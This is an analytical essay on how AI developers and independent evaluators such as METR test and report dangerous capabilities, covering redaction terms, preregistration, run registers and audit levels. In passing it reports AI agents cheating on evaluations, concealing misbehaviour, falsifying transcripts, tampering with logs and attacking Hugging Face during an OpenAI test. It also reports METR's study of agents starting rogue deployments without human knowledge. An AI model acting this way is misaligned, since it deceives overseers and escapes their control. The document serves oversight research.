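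The other reason for withholding details is safety. Anthropic keeps some of its thresholds and results from the public, though it shares the complete assessment with outside testing partners. It publishes no results from the nuclear tests it runs with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, and even Anthropic receives only high-level figures from them. OpenAI kept the tasks and marking scheme of its GPT-4 study private. These precautions make sense for anything that would tell an attacker which steps a model can help with, but they don't explain why the o3 card doesn't state which of the experts' scores mattered for the decision. OpenAI had already published the scores, and adding that information would not have taught anyone how to grow a virus.

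### When the developer assumes the danger

Stein-Perlman writes that a developer can show a model is safe by showing either that it lacks dangerous abilities or that it is safe even if it has them. Until Opus 4, companies relied on the first approach. Within about three months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous abilities in biology.

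In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI says it acted early because it didn't consider it acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong safeguards should be. Safeguards against hacking came later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity.

Suppose a trial is too small to detect the help a model gives. If the developer must prove danger before adding safeguards, it can release the model without them after a null result. If it assumes danger, the safeguards stay until it has much better evidence for removing them. Under that assumption, the framings described above lose most of their use in biology, because stressing that a model is weaker than its sibling achieves nothing if both get the same protections. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same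 chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5, according to its *Transparency Hub*.

The developer now has to show that the safeguards work. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* explains that the company must stop extremists from misusing the model through its service and from stealing the weights. Numbers about safeguards can mislead too. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. That could mean an increase from 9 percent of such activity to 90 percent, or from 1 percent to only 10 percent. A regulator needs to know how much still gets through and how many of the blocked requests were harmless. OpenAI acknowledges that the measures can interfere with ordinary users.

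A developer that assumes its model has reached one level of danger must still rule out the next. OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity but rules out Critical because, in its tests, the two larger models, Sol and Terra, couldn't carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without help. The earlier questions about thresholds, comparisons and effort all apply to that claim. Such claims may also become harder to check. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview card, the company's February 2026 policy puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. That could produce better judgements, but it gives outsiders fewer fixed thresholds to hold the company to.

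### Numbers that exaggerate what a model can do

Framing can also make a model look more capable than it is. Chan found several examples in launch announcements, where companies have a commercial reason to make their models look capable. OpenAI advertised GPT-4o with a score of 88.7 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after letting it reason step by step, but compared it with scores from rival models that hadn't done so. Tested the same way as those models, GPT-4o scored 87.2 percent. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, it compared it with scores from the original GPT-4, released a year earlier. GPT-4 Turbo, which had since replaced that model, beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores.

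A claim of danger can have the same effect. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations, to secure their own software. Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating, and some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on a range of hacking benchmarks.

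Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence for each half of the claim. To assess the half about exploiting flaws, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI concluded that this half was true.

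The sceptics' numbers were accurate too. Some sceptics relied on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, but the version in Project Glasswing was much stronger. Others compared the models on benchmarks where both scored near the maximum, which left little room for a difference to appear.

Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May 2026 was 262 percent above the 2025 level, or about 3.6 times as high. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. If organisations spent 3.6 times as much on searching, and each dollar found as many flaws as before, the count would rise by the same factor with no improvement in the model. Separating the two explanations would require giving an older model the same budget and code.

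Two smaller pieces of evidence suggest that earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already used several other AI tools, so there may have been little left to find, and the result is weaker evidence about ordinary software.

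Epoch AI judged that it was unclear how much Mythos Preview had improved flaw-finding in practice. It thought the model's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious, partly because a model that can write a working attack can check whether a flaw is real. These improvements save human experts a lot of time, but they are narrower than readers would infer from the word "leap" and a count that had more than tripled.

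## What if the company under review decides what outsiders see and publish?

An outside evaluator has no model to sell, so the regulator in the fictional case may trust the evaluator's report more than the developer's. But outsiders can study an unreleased model only if the developer lets them in, and the developer usually sets conditions. A signature on the evaluator's report will show that nobody has altered the text since it was signed, but not what the evaluator had to leave out or never saw.

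### The terms of access

An access agreement can limit the evidence in several ways:

- Scope. If the agreement covers only single chat messages, the evaluator can't report what the model does as an agent.
- Dates. An evaluator who may look only at May's tests won't find out about a worse run in April.
- Data supplied. The developer picks the files. An evaluator who gets one of the six runs may have no idea that there are five more.
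- Time on site. In two days, an evaluator may manage to read the transcripts but not to question the staff who built the test.
- Confidentiality. The evaluator may be unable to show a puzzling result to an outside expert who could explain it.
- Redaction. The developer can delete the sentence reporting that the model failed more than 5 times in five of the six runs.
- Approval. The developer can hold the report back until the evaluator changes it.
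- Withdrawal. The developer can end the project, and the regulator may never learn that it began.

The terms on scope, dates, data and time limit what the evaluator learns, and the other terms limit what it can pass on. Evaluators also restrict information internally. According to *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes leaks less likely but leaves fewer colleagues who could spot a mistake.

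### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard non-disclosure agreement and got three very different time horizons. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before it was published. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the reviewers would check for confidential information and not try to change METR's conclusions about risk. METR says it changed no conclusions and softened nothing in response to the review, and that it could freely publish anything based only on public information.

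The published text partly supports this account. METR wrote that Sol had cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and that some of METR's evidence came from incidents OpenAI had reported to it. A company determined to protect its image would probably have removed those statements.

But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. If one of those confidential incidents had convinced METR that Sol was too dangerous to release, OpenAI could have stopped METR from saying so. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The warning is sensible because an informal understanding is most likely to fail when the findings are bad enough to stop a release.

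### The Frontier Risk Report

A month earlier, METR had published a report under terms that gave companies less control over the text. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small ones but couldn't make them hard to shut down.

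METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. No company had the right to approve that report. METR sent the companies a draft as notice a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

However, any company could leave the project silently until it had approved some of its information for publication. METR names no company that left, but readers wouldn't have heard about a silent exit. Such exits could distort an industry-wide report. If eight companies took part, METR found something worrying at four, and three of those four left, the report would cover five companies and describe a problem at only one. This is Dye's problem of the silent manager again, because readers can't distinguish a company that left from one that never joined.

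The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR noted these changes only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It pushed back on relatively few redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR attributes these choices partly to its need for good working relationships.

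Dropping a weak claim is ordinary editing. Avoiding comparisons between companies does more harm, because a regulator with few inspectors needs to know which company to visit first.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI to investigate, and METR published their findings on 26 August.

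OpenAI limited the outside team's review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI's internal investigation and planned fixes were also out of scope. The team had seven specific questions to answer. The report is therefore useful evidence about what the agents did in that period, but a regulator can't use it to judge whether the fixes work or how the attack relates to what happened in training.

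The team spent six days on site over three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, which lasted two days. It invited the team back in early August to answer questions about how it had compiled the data, and again in mid-August to provide a fuller set of transcripts. On the last visit, the team discovered that "PHASEONE", a term used throughout the agents' messages, was the name of an agent and not a stage of a project, as they had thought. If OpenAI had not invited the team back, the mistake might well have ended up in a signed and authentic report.

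By the end, the team had about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files. Three people reading 12 hours a day for all six days would have had about 10 minutes for each transcript, though each was extremely long, and no time for the messages. The team gave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. METR combined attempts to trick the scorer and attempts to tamper with logs into one category because the AI classifier was so poor at telling them apart.

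The data also lacked a small fraction of the activity connected with the attack, and the agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. METR analysed only agents that had used a shared message board, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, so its findings explain a good deal about the agents that joined in but much less about why most didn't.

OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the investigation, which both sides had agreed METR could describe. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations, so METR paraphrased others in curly brackets. Readers have to trust METR that these paraphrases are fair.

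OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone as a result. In June, METR had said that OpenAI's review led to no change of tone. METR stands by its August conclusions, and some of these edits were simple corrections. But emphasis can determine what readers take from accurate facts, and readers can't compare the published version with the earlier drafts.

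### Redaction summary statements

In a redaction summary statement near the top of the August report, METR declares that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report notes. OpenAI could still have removed important material if the report describes the removal, as well as any amount of unimportant material. METR decides what counts as important, and it called this a subjective judgement in the Frontier Risk Report.

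Such a statement can help with omissions in a way that a signature can't, because METR has read the deleted passages and can tell readers whether they matter. Its value depends on METR's honesty and judgement.

There is some reason to trust METR as a witness. According to METR, it is funded by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which it valued at roughly $400,000 for the Hugging Face investigation. Its need to be invited back probably puts more pressure on it than any financial tie.

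A statement that nothing important was redacted covers only what METR saw. If the developer in the fictional case gives an evaluator one run out of six, the evaluator can still truthfully declare that the developer redacted nothing important. "Important" also means important to the evaluator's conclusions. A detail that has no bearing on whether agents could start a rogue deployment might matter a great deal to a regulator investigating a company's security.

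Companies can also leave evidence out without redacting anything. In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covered a risk report that Anthropic issued in February. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions. But the report relied heavily on evidence that outsiders couldn't see, including internal tests and a staff survey, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude it.

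Readers can judge redactions better from a list of what was removed than from a general assurance that the redactions don't matter. After METR published its 2025 report on GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, listed the redactions in a reply on an online forum. They included details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. Sato repeated that none of these had affected METR's conclusions, but a reader who thought the checklist was crucial could now dispute that.

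### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR got much deeper access at Anthropic between August and October. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or roughly 140 working days. The three investigators at OpenAI had at most 18 working days between them. The team at Anthropic interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on unreleased models, computing and staffing, although its access was still restricted, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

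The publication terms were also clearer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR used that right to report that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

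| METR's work in 2026 | What the company could do | What METR told readers about omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report (May) | Redact or anonymise non-public information, or leave silently before approving any | Nothing important missing beyond what the report notes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | Block anything based on non-public information | OpenAI's review changed no conclusions |
| Hugging Face investigation (August) | Redact non-public information, except the general scope and terms | Nothing important missing beyond what the report notes |
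| Anthropic assessment (November) | Redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence is missing |

The project in the last row had the deepest access, even though its row looks the worst. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the three METR researchers had based their review on a single internal report, so they had far fewer secrets to reveal. A regulator shouldn't measure an evaluator's independence by the number of redactions, because a company has little reason to redact a review when the evaluator had limited access.

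METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The evidence METR could publish is weaker than this suggests. Its main estimate from benchmark scores is 1.9 times the earlier pace, but Lorica notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

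The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) infers in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to print. That may be right, since METR found the redacted evidence the most informative. But METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another expert who read the same documents might reach a different figure.

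Access also let METR disagree with Anthropic in public. Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

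The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out most of the company's doubt. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider who saw only the public version would have had much less reason to think so.

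### Why METR accepts these terms

METR argues that companies should be able to show outsiders technical details without those details spreading further, and that they can reasonably check a draft for secrets. It also wanted to try out evaluation methods without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. In the Hugging Face case, it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and it admits that this worry affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR has long refused the title of auditor, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots.

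One reader of the Frontier Risk Report commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That is a fair description of a voluntary system, although companies now have more to lose by refusing outside evaluation. Anthropic has publicly committed to stronger outside assessment and signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But it also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to others. A company with several evaluators could favour the most accommodating one and still keep its pledge.

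Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the Hugging Face investigators, raised a different objection, writing in a personal capacity that the science of losing control of AI is still too young for outsiders simply to verify companies' claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the danger, and that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. The Anthropic assessment supports this. If experts agreed on how to interpret the evidence, a trusted evaluator could interpret it for everyone. Since they don't, other researchers need to see the evidence to find out who is right.

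METR has since tried to take more control of the questions. According to its *Updates* page, in July, the day before its first visit to OpenAI, it published an outline of what investigators should ask after an incident, what access they might need and how they should share the findings. Its current proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, covers a developer's internal work more broadly. It lists the questions on which METR thinks the public needs more evidence and describes how developers could work with METR to produce and share that evidence. METR has separate guidance on whether training may be hiding signs of worse misbehaviour, whether a company's agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

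If the list of questions is published, readers can notice when a report omits one. The guidance on training would also cover the kind of incident that OpenAI excluded from the Hugging Face investigation. But a developer still has to agree to take part.

### A request from Parliament

In November, a committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter on 4 December, saying that the redacted information is commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

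There is also a non-commercial reason for the redactions. If the redacted pages describe how to speed up AI research, publishing them could worsen the acceleration that METR was measuring. That is a reason not to publish the report, but a much weaker reason not to show it to a few people who promise to keep it secret. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, made this point in a reply the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to go further and subpoena the full report.

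A copy could leak from a committee, and its members may lack the expertise to judge a technical dispute about benchmarks. But they could check whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusion as strongly as METR believes, which no other outsider can do.

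## Which added rules would close which gap?

Showing a parliamentary committee the redacted METR report would address the problem of evidence that no outsider can check. It would not reveal hidden runs or fix a badly chosen test. Most proposals for better AI evaluations are similarly narrow, so a regulator has to know which failure each one addresses, what burden it imposes and how a developer could still get round it.

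### Registering the plan

Preregistration means recording the test and analysis plans before anyone knows the results. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) sets out a six-phase procedure for preregistering AI evaluations. In the first three phases, the evaluators state why they are testing the model, choose and justify a method, decide how they will analyse the data, and write a project plan. They deposit all this in a repository that records the date, either publicly or for chosen readers such as a regulator. They then collect and analyse the data, draw conclusions, and file a final report beside the plan, explaining every departure from it.

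The developer in the fictional case would have to register its 200 requests, the single attempt at each, the scoring rule and the limit of 5 failures. It could still change any of these, but readers would see the change and the reason. It would also have to register which runs count. Carro and colleagues suggest specifying in advance which tests will be used to track progress during development and which to evaluate the final model. An engineer who had done this couldn't see 11 failures and then decide that the run had only been for debugging.

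Some evidence suggests that preregistration helps. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), machine learning researchers followed a registration template in an example exercise and then gave interviews. Without the template, several might have produced biased estimates of their models' performance. The study was small and concerned what people might have done, so it can't show how large the benefit is. According to Carro and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has said it uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining their quality.

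The main drawback is the time evaluators need to write the plan before they start and keep records throughout. Carro and colleagues consider their procedure unsuitable for very short deadlines, purely exploratory work and routine tests with settled methods. The exception for short deadlines is a problem because developers often test new models under severe time pressure just before release, when a regulator most needs a plan.

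Preregistration also doesn't guarantee that a test will better measure what it is meant to measure, as *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* acknowledges. A developer could register 200 English chat messages as a test of an agent, follow the plan exactly, and learn little about the agent.

A dishonest developer could run the test first and register a suitable plan afterwards. Carro and colleagues note that reviewers can discourage this by requiring changes to the plan before the run. For example, if the regulator replaced 40 of the 200 requests, the secret run would no longer match the plan, and the developer would have to run the test again.

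### A register of runs

A developer can also carry out a registered plan six times and report only the best run. To prevent this, a regulator could keep a register in which developers enter every run before starting it. Each entry would get a number and stay open until the developer filed a result, even if the run crashed. In the fictional case, the regulator would see six entries and one result, and could demand the other five.

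Medicine shows what such a register can reveal. The FDA knows about drug trials that never appear in a journal, because companies must register in advance every trial they intend to use to win its approval. For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of trials of 12 antidepressants, which had involved 12,564 patients, and searched for matching publications. *Reporting bias in medical research* summarises what they found:

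| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published | Published as positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 37 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 14 | 11 |
| All | 74 | 51 | 48 |

Someone who read only the journals would have thought 94 percent of the trials succeeded, but the FDA's figure was 51 percent. The drugs' apparent effect was also 32 percent larger in the published trials.

The FDA's records revealed altered results as well as missing ones. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* extended the comparison to 105 trials. Ten trials that the FDA had not considered positive were reported as positive in journals, because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome with a secondary one. Readers could not have discovered this without the FDA's reviews.

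Registration protected the regulator more than the public. The FDA had the complete results, but doctors who relied on journals did not. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) later repeated the comparison for newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials but only 7 of the 15 negative ones. That was better than in the earlier study, where only 3 of the 36 negative or questionable trials were published without a positive conclusion. A confidential register of AI tests would likewise help the regulator decide, but customers, insurers and other researchers would still see only what the developer chose to publish.

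### Why private AI runs are harder to catch

The 74 antidepressant trials averaged about 170 patients each. A company can't recruit that many people without involving doctors and clinic staff, who would know about a secret trial. But an AI developer can send 200 requests to its own model in minutes, on its own machines, and then register the next run as the first. An inspector would have little evidence of the earlier run beyond the developer's own logs and any employees willing to talk.

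A register is easier to enforce if each run requires something the developer doesn't have. In the Attestable Audits design, the auditor encrypts the test questions so that only a particular enclave can read them, which prevents the developer from rehearsing on them elsewhere. The enclave would also have to log the start of every run, because otherwise a run stopped halfway would leave no trace.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes another way to tackle private rehearsals, in research that uses language models to classify data. A researcher can keep rewording the prompt or changing the settings until the model gives the desired result, and then present that version as the original plan. Ordinary preregistration can't prevent this because the model is already available, so the researcher can test it before registering.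 The paper therefore proposes registering an experiment for a model that hasn't been released yet. The researcher perfects the procedure on current models, registers it with rules for which future models qualify, and runs it on the first qualifying model that comes out.

The researchers tested the idea on two questions with known answers. In one, models estimated how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, when the true number was presumably zero. In the other, models judged which of two days' meals contained fewer calories, when neither day was lower on average. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. About 73 percent of the time, a combination that produced a false result on one model failed to do so on the next. They also registered their own experiment in March 2026 and waited for the next model, Grok 4.20. Of 7 combinations that had produced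 a false result on the previous model, 6 failed to do so on Grok 4.20.

The calorie results probably make the method look better than it is. Thomas and colleagues counted a result as false if a model chose the second day in at least 53 percent of roughly 100 cases. Coin tosses would reach that level 31 percent of the time, so some of these results may have been due to chance. Chance results often disappear with a new model anyway.

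For safety tests, the method suits outside evaluators better than developers. An evaluator who fixes the procedure before a model exists can't adjust it to make that model look good, but the developer has the model long before its release and can adjust the model to the procedure. A developer's new model also tends to resemble its old one, so false results could carry over from one to the other. When Thomas and colleagues looked only at models from a single provider, their method still stopped at least half of the false results, but up to half could remain.

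### Fix the model, then draw the questions

A more direct way to make rehearsals useless is to choose the questions only after the developer has finished the model. Luck and colleagues, who showed that a model certified as over 99 percent accurate could score below 30 percent on fresh data, also designed a procedure to prevent this:

1. The developer commits to its model by sending the auditor a fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them.
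2. The auditor draws new test items at random from the kind of data the audit is about.
3. The developer supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model meets the pass mark on those items.

Drawing the questions after the developer commits to a model prevents the developer from fitting the model to them. It also removes the benefit of a lucky practice run, because the luck won't carry over to new questions.

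Because the questions are independent of the model, ordinary statistics apply. Let t be the highest error rate that the auditor wants to accept, n the number of test items and δ a safety margin. The model passes if its error rate on the test is at most t + δ. The chance of wrongly failing a model whose true error rate is t or lower, and the chance of wrongly passing one whose true rate is above t + 2δ, are then each at most

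2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 items and a margin of 2 percentage points, this is about 0.07 percent. Narrowing the margin to 1 point takes 40,000 items for the same certainty. Because the formula works for any error rate, it overstates the number of items needed when failures are rare. For the fictional test of 200 requests, keeping each risk below 5 percent would require a margin of almost 10 points, which is far too wide for a limit of 2.5 percent. An exact calculation for low failure rates gives a much narrower margin, but reliably distinguishing a model with a 2.5 percent failure rate from one with a 5 percent rate still takes far more than 200 requests.

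It is easy to overlook when the provider will see the test data. Luck and colleagues examined nine published cryptographic schemes for certifying models and found six at least partly vulnerable to a provider that knows the audit in advance. Many of the schemes' designers hadn't specified this timing, or had suggested using public data.

#### Why used questions lose their value

The developer has to run its model on the questions to produce the proof in the third step, so it learns what they are. If the auditor uses them again, the developer can train its next model on them first. Luck and colleagues conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it uses public data or reuses data the developer already knows most of. Their attacks on accuracy and fairness audits worked even when the developer knew only a small part of the data.

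Reusing test questions is safer in an enclave, which hides them, but the published score still reveals some information about them. A developer that submits many slightly different models can keep the changes that raise the score and gradually fit its model to questions it has never read.

Repeated submissions can let a bad model pass by chance, even with new questions each time. In the fictional test, the model that fails on 5 percent of requests would have a 72 percent chance of passing at least once in 20 runs. But because the auditor supplies the questions, it knows how many attempts the developer has made and can limit them or raise the standard. A longer test also helps. If a bad model's chance of passing is 0.07 percent per attempt, its chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts is only 1.3 percent.

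The expense comes from writing the questions. If experts wrote 350 new virology questions for each audit, auditors could measure a score near 50 percent only to within about 5 points either way. New tasks that take an agent many hours cost far more. An auditor could spread the expense across audits by building a large secret question bank, drawing a random sample for each audit and retiring the questions that a developer had seen.

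Fresh questions also can't rescue the wrong kind of test, any more than preregistration can.

### Letting someone else choose or repeat the test

An independent evaluator can catch a poor choice of test because it doesn't have to use the developer's version. For example, OpenAI's o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59 percent when OpenAI gave them multiple-choice virology questions with one correct option each. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models a harder version that required them to identify every correct option. According to Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, o3 scored 44 percent on this version and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI's version may have been too easy to show the improvement. SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI can't have ignored it, but someone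 who read only that report would have thought that the models' virology skills had stopped improving.

Such second opinions are rare. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2 percent of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Among 181 groups of results reported by several organisations, 52 percent differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold. These disagreements don't prove that anyone made a mistake, because the threshold doesn't account for random variation and the organisations may have used different settings. But a regulator who sees a disagreement learns that the choice of tester or settings may matter, which a single score couldn't have shown.

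A regulator that can commission only one piece of outside work should usually ask for new tests, because repeating the developer's tests can reproduce a bad scorer's errors.

The evaluator needs protection from the company it evaluates. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and audit firms. Standard contract terms would stop a company from shopping around for a friendly auditor. They also call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the company under review. Companies should be able to correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. That distinction would have been useful in METR's negotiations over tone and emphasis.

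### Standards for written reports

Better reporting costs much less than a new test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulted 23 experts and drew up a checklist for reports on tests of chemical and biological abilities. Among other things, a developer that follows it states:

- the exact model version and which safeguards were active
- how the testers elicited the model's abilities
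- how many runs they made and how uncertain the result is
- which scores would have established or ruled out a dangerous ability
- what evidence would have changed the overall conclusion, and whether the developer registered this in advance
- any notable disagreement about what the results mean

With the fourth item, readers of the o3 report could have worked out what "on the cusp" meant. The third item would help with hidden runs, because a developer that made six runs would have to report all six or give a false number. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, which confirms in the report that it has seen it. Readers then have to trust that body, as they trust METR's statements about redactions.

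In October 2025, Reed and colleagues assessed the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against this checklist. Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven. None of the three companies included an example question, described its elicitation in full, or stated concretely what results would have overturned its conclusions about the model's abilities.

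The gaps affected what readers could conclude. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores to Google's six tests of Gemini, the model scored higher than the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favours Gemini because the experts took a harder version of the test. Even so, comparing Gemini with experts makes Google's results look considerably more worrying than comparing it with older Gemini models.

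Reed and colleagues had helped write the checklist, which came out after all three reports. They sent their assessments to the companies and considered objections, but they acknowledge that others might score the reports differently. The comparison is a good guide to what was missing in spring 2025, but a poor guide to what companies report now. STREAM also covers only reporting, not the quality of the test, so a developer could earn a high score by describing a useless test perfectly.

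*Audit Cards*, by Staufer and colleagues, focuses more on the people behind the evaluation. Evaluators report who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. They also state when their findings will be out of date, for example after further training. Such a card would have shown readers how long METR spent at OpenAI and who decided the scope. But Staufer and colleagues score only openness, so an evaluator could get full marks for the item on review by admitting that it had no outside review and explaining why.

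*Evaluation Cards* gathers published results automatically and flags what is missing. About 96.5 percent of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run, such as the temperature or the maximum answer length. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider reported a score, the developers supplied none of these settings, and the outsiders supplied about 17 percent of them. The tool draws on leaderboards and shared data files, so some of the missing settings may be in company documents it didn't cover.

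The cards also have a field for a link to a preregistered plan, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks. Some AI researchers do preregister, including David Gringras and the team behind the laboratory trial with novices, but this is evidently uncommon. *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding appeal by the developer of a format for recording test plans, argues that the missing piece is a way for outsiders to check such plans. But a better file format wouldn't give companies a reason to use it.

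NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2, is more general. The initial public draft, from January 2026, has sections on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results. According to the PRML proposal, the draft likens writing down criteria in advance to scientific preregistration. The practices are voluntary and cover only automated benchmarks, which the draft says cannot meet every evaluation objective. They do not cover trials with novices or long investigations by experts.

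### Four levels of assurance

Reporting standards assume that the company is telling the truth. The four AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues describe how far an auditor has gone in checking:

- Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as the minimum for all frontier AI.
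- Level 2 gives auditors more confidential information, so they depend less on the company's statements and can assess risks across the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- Level 3 requires auditors to take still less on trust and to examine more of the company's systems and procedures.
- Level 4 lets auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

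Technical and organisational obstacles keep the top two levels out of reach for now, and they are easiest to see at Level 4. An auditor at Level 2 can check the documents and models that a company provides. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to establish that the company had provided everything, including tests run on machines the auditor didn't know existed. Methods for doing this while protecting trade secrets are still immature. Companies would also have to give auditors access to far more of their work, and there are too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for research to make the higher levels possible and affordable, and for the leading companies to try them.

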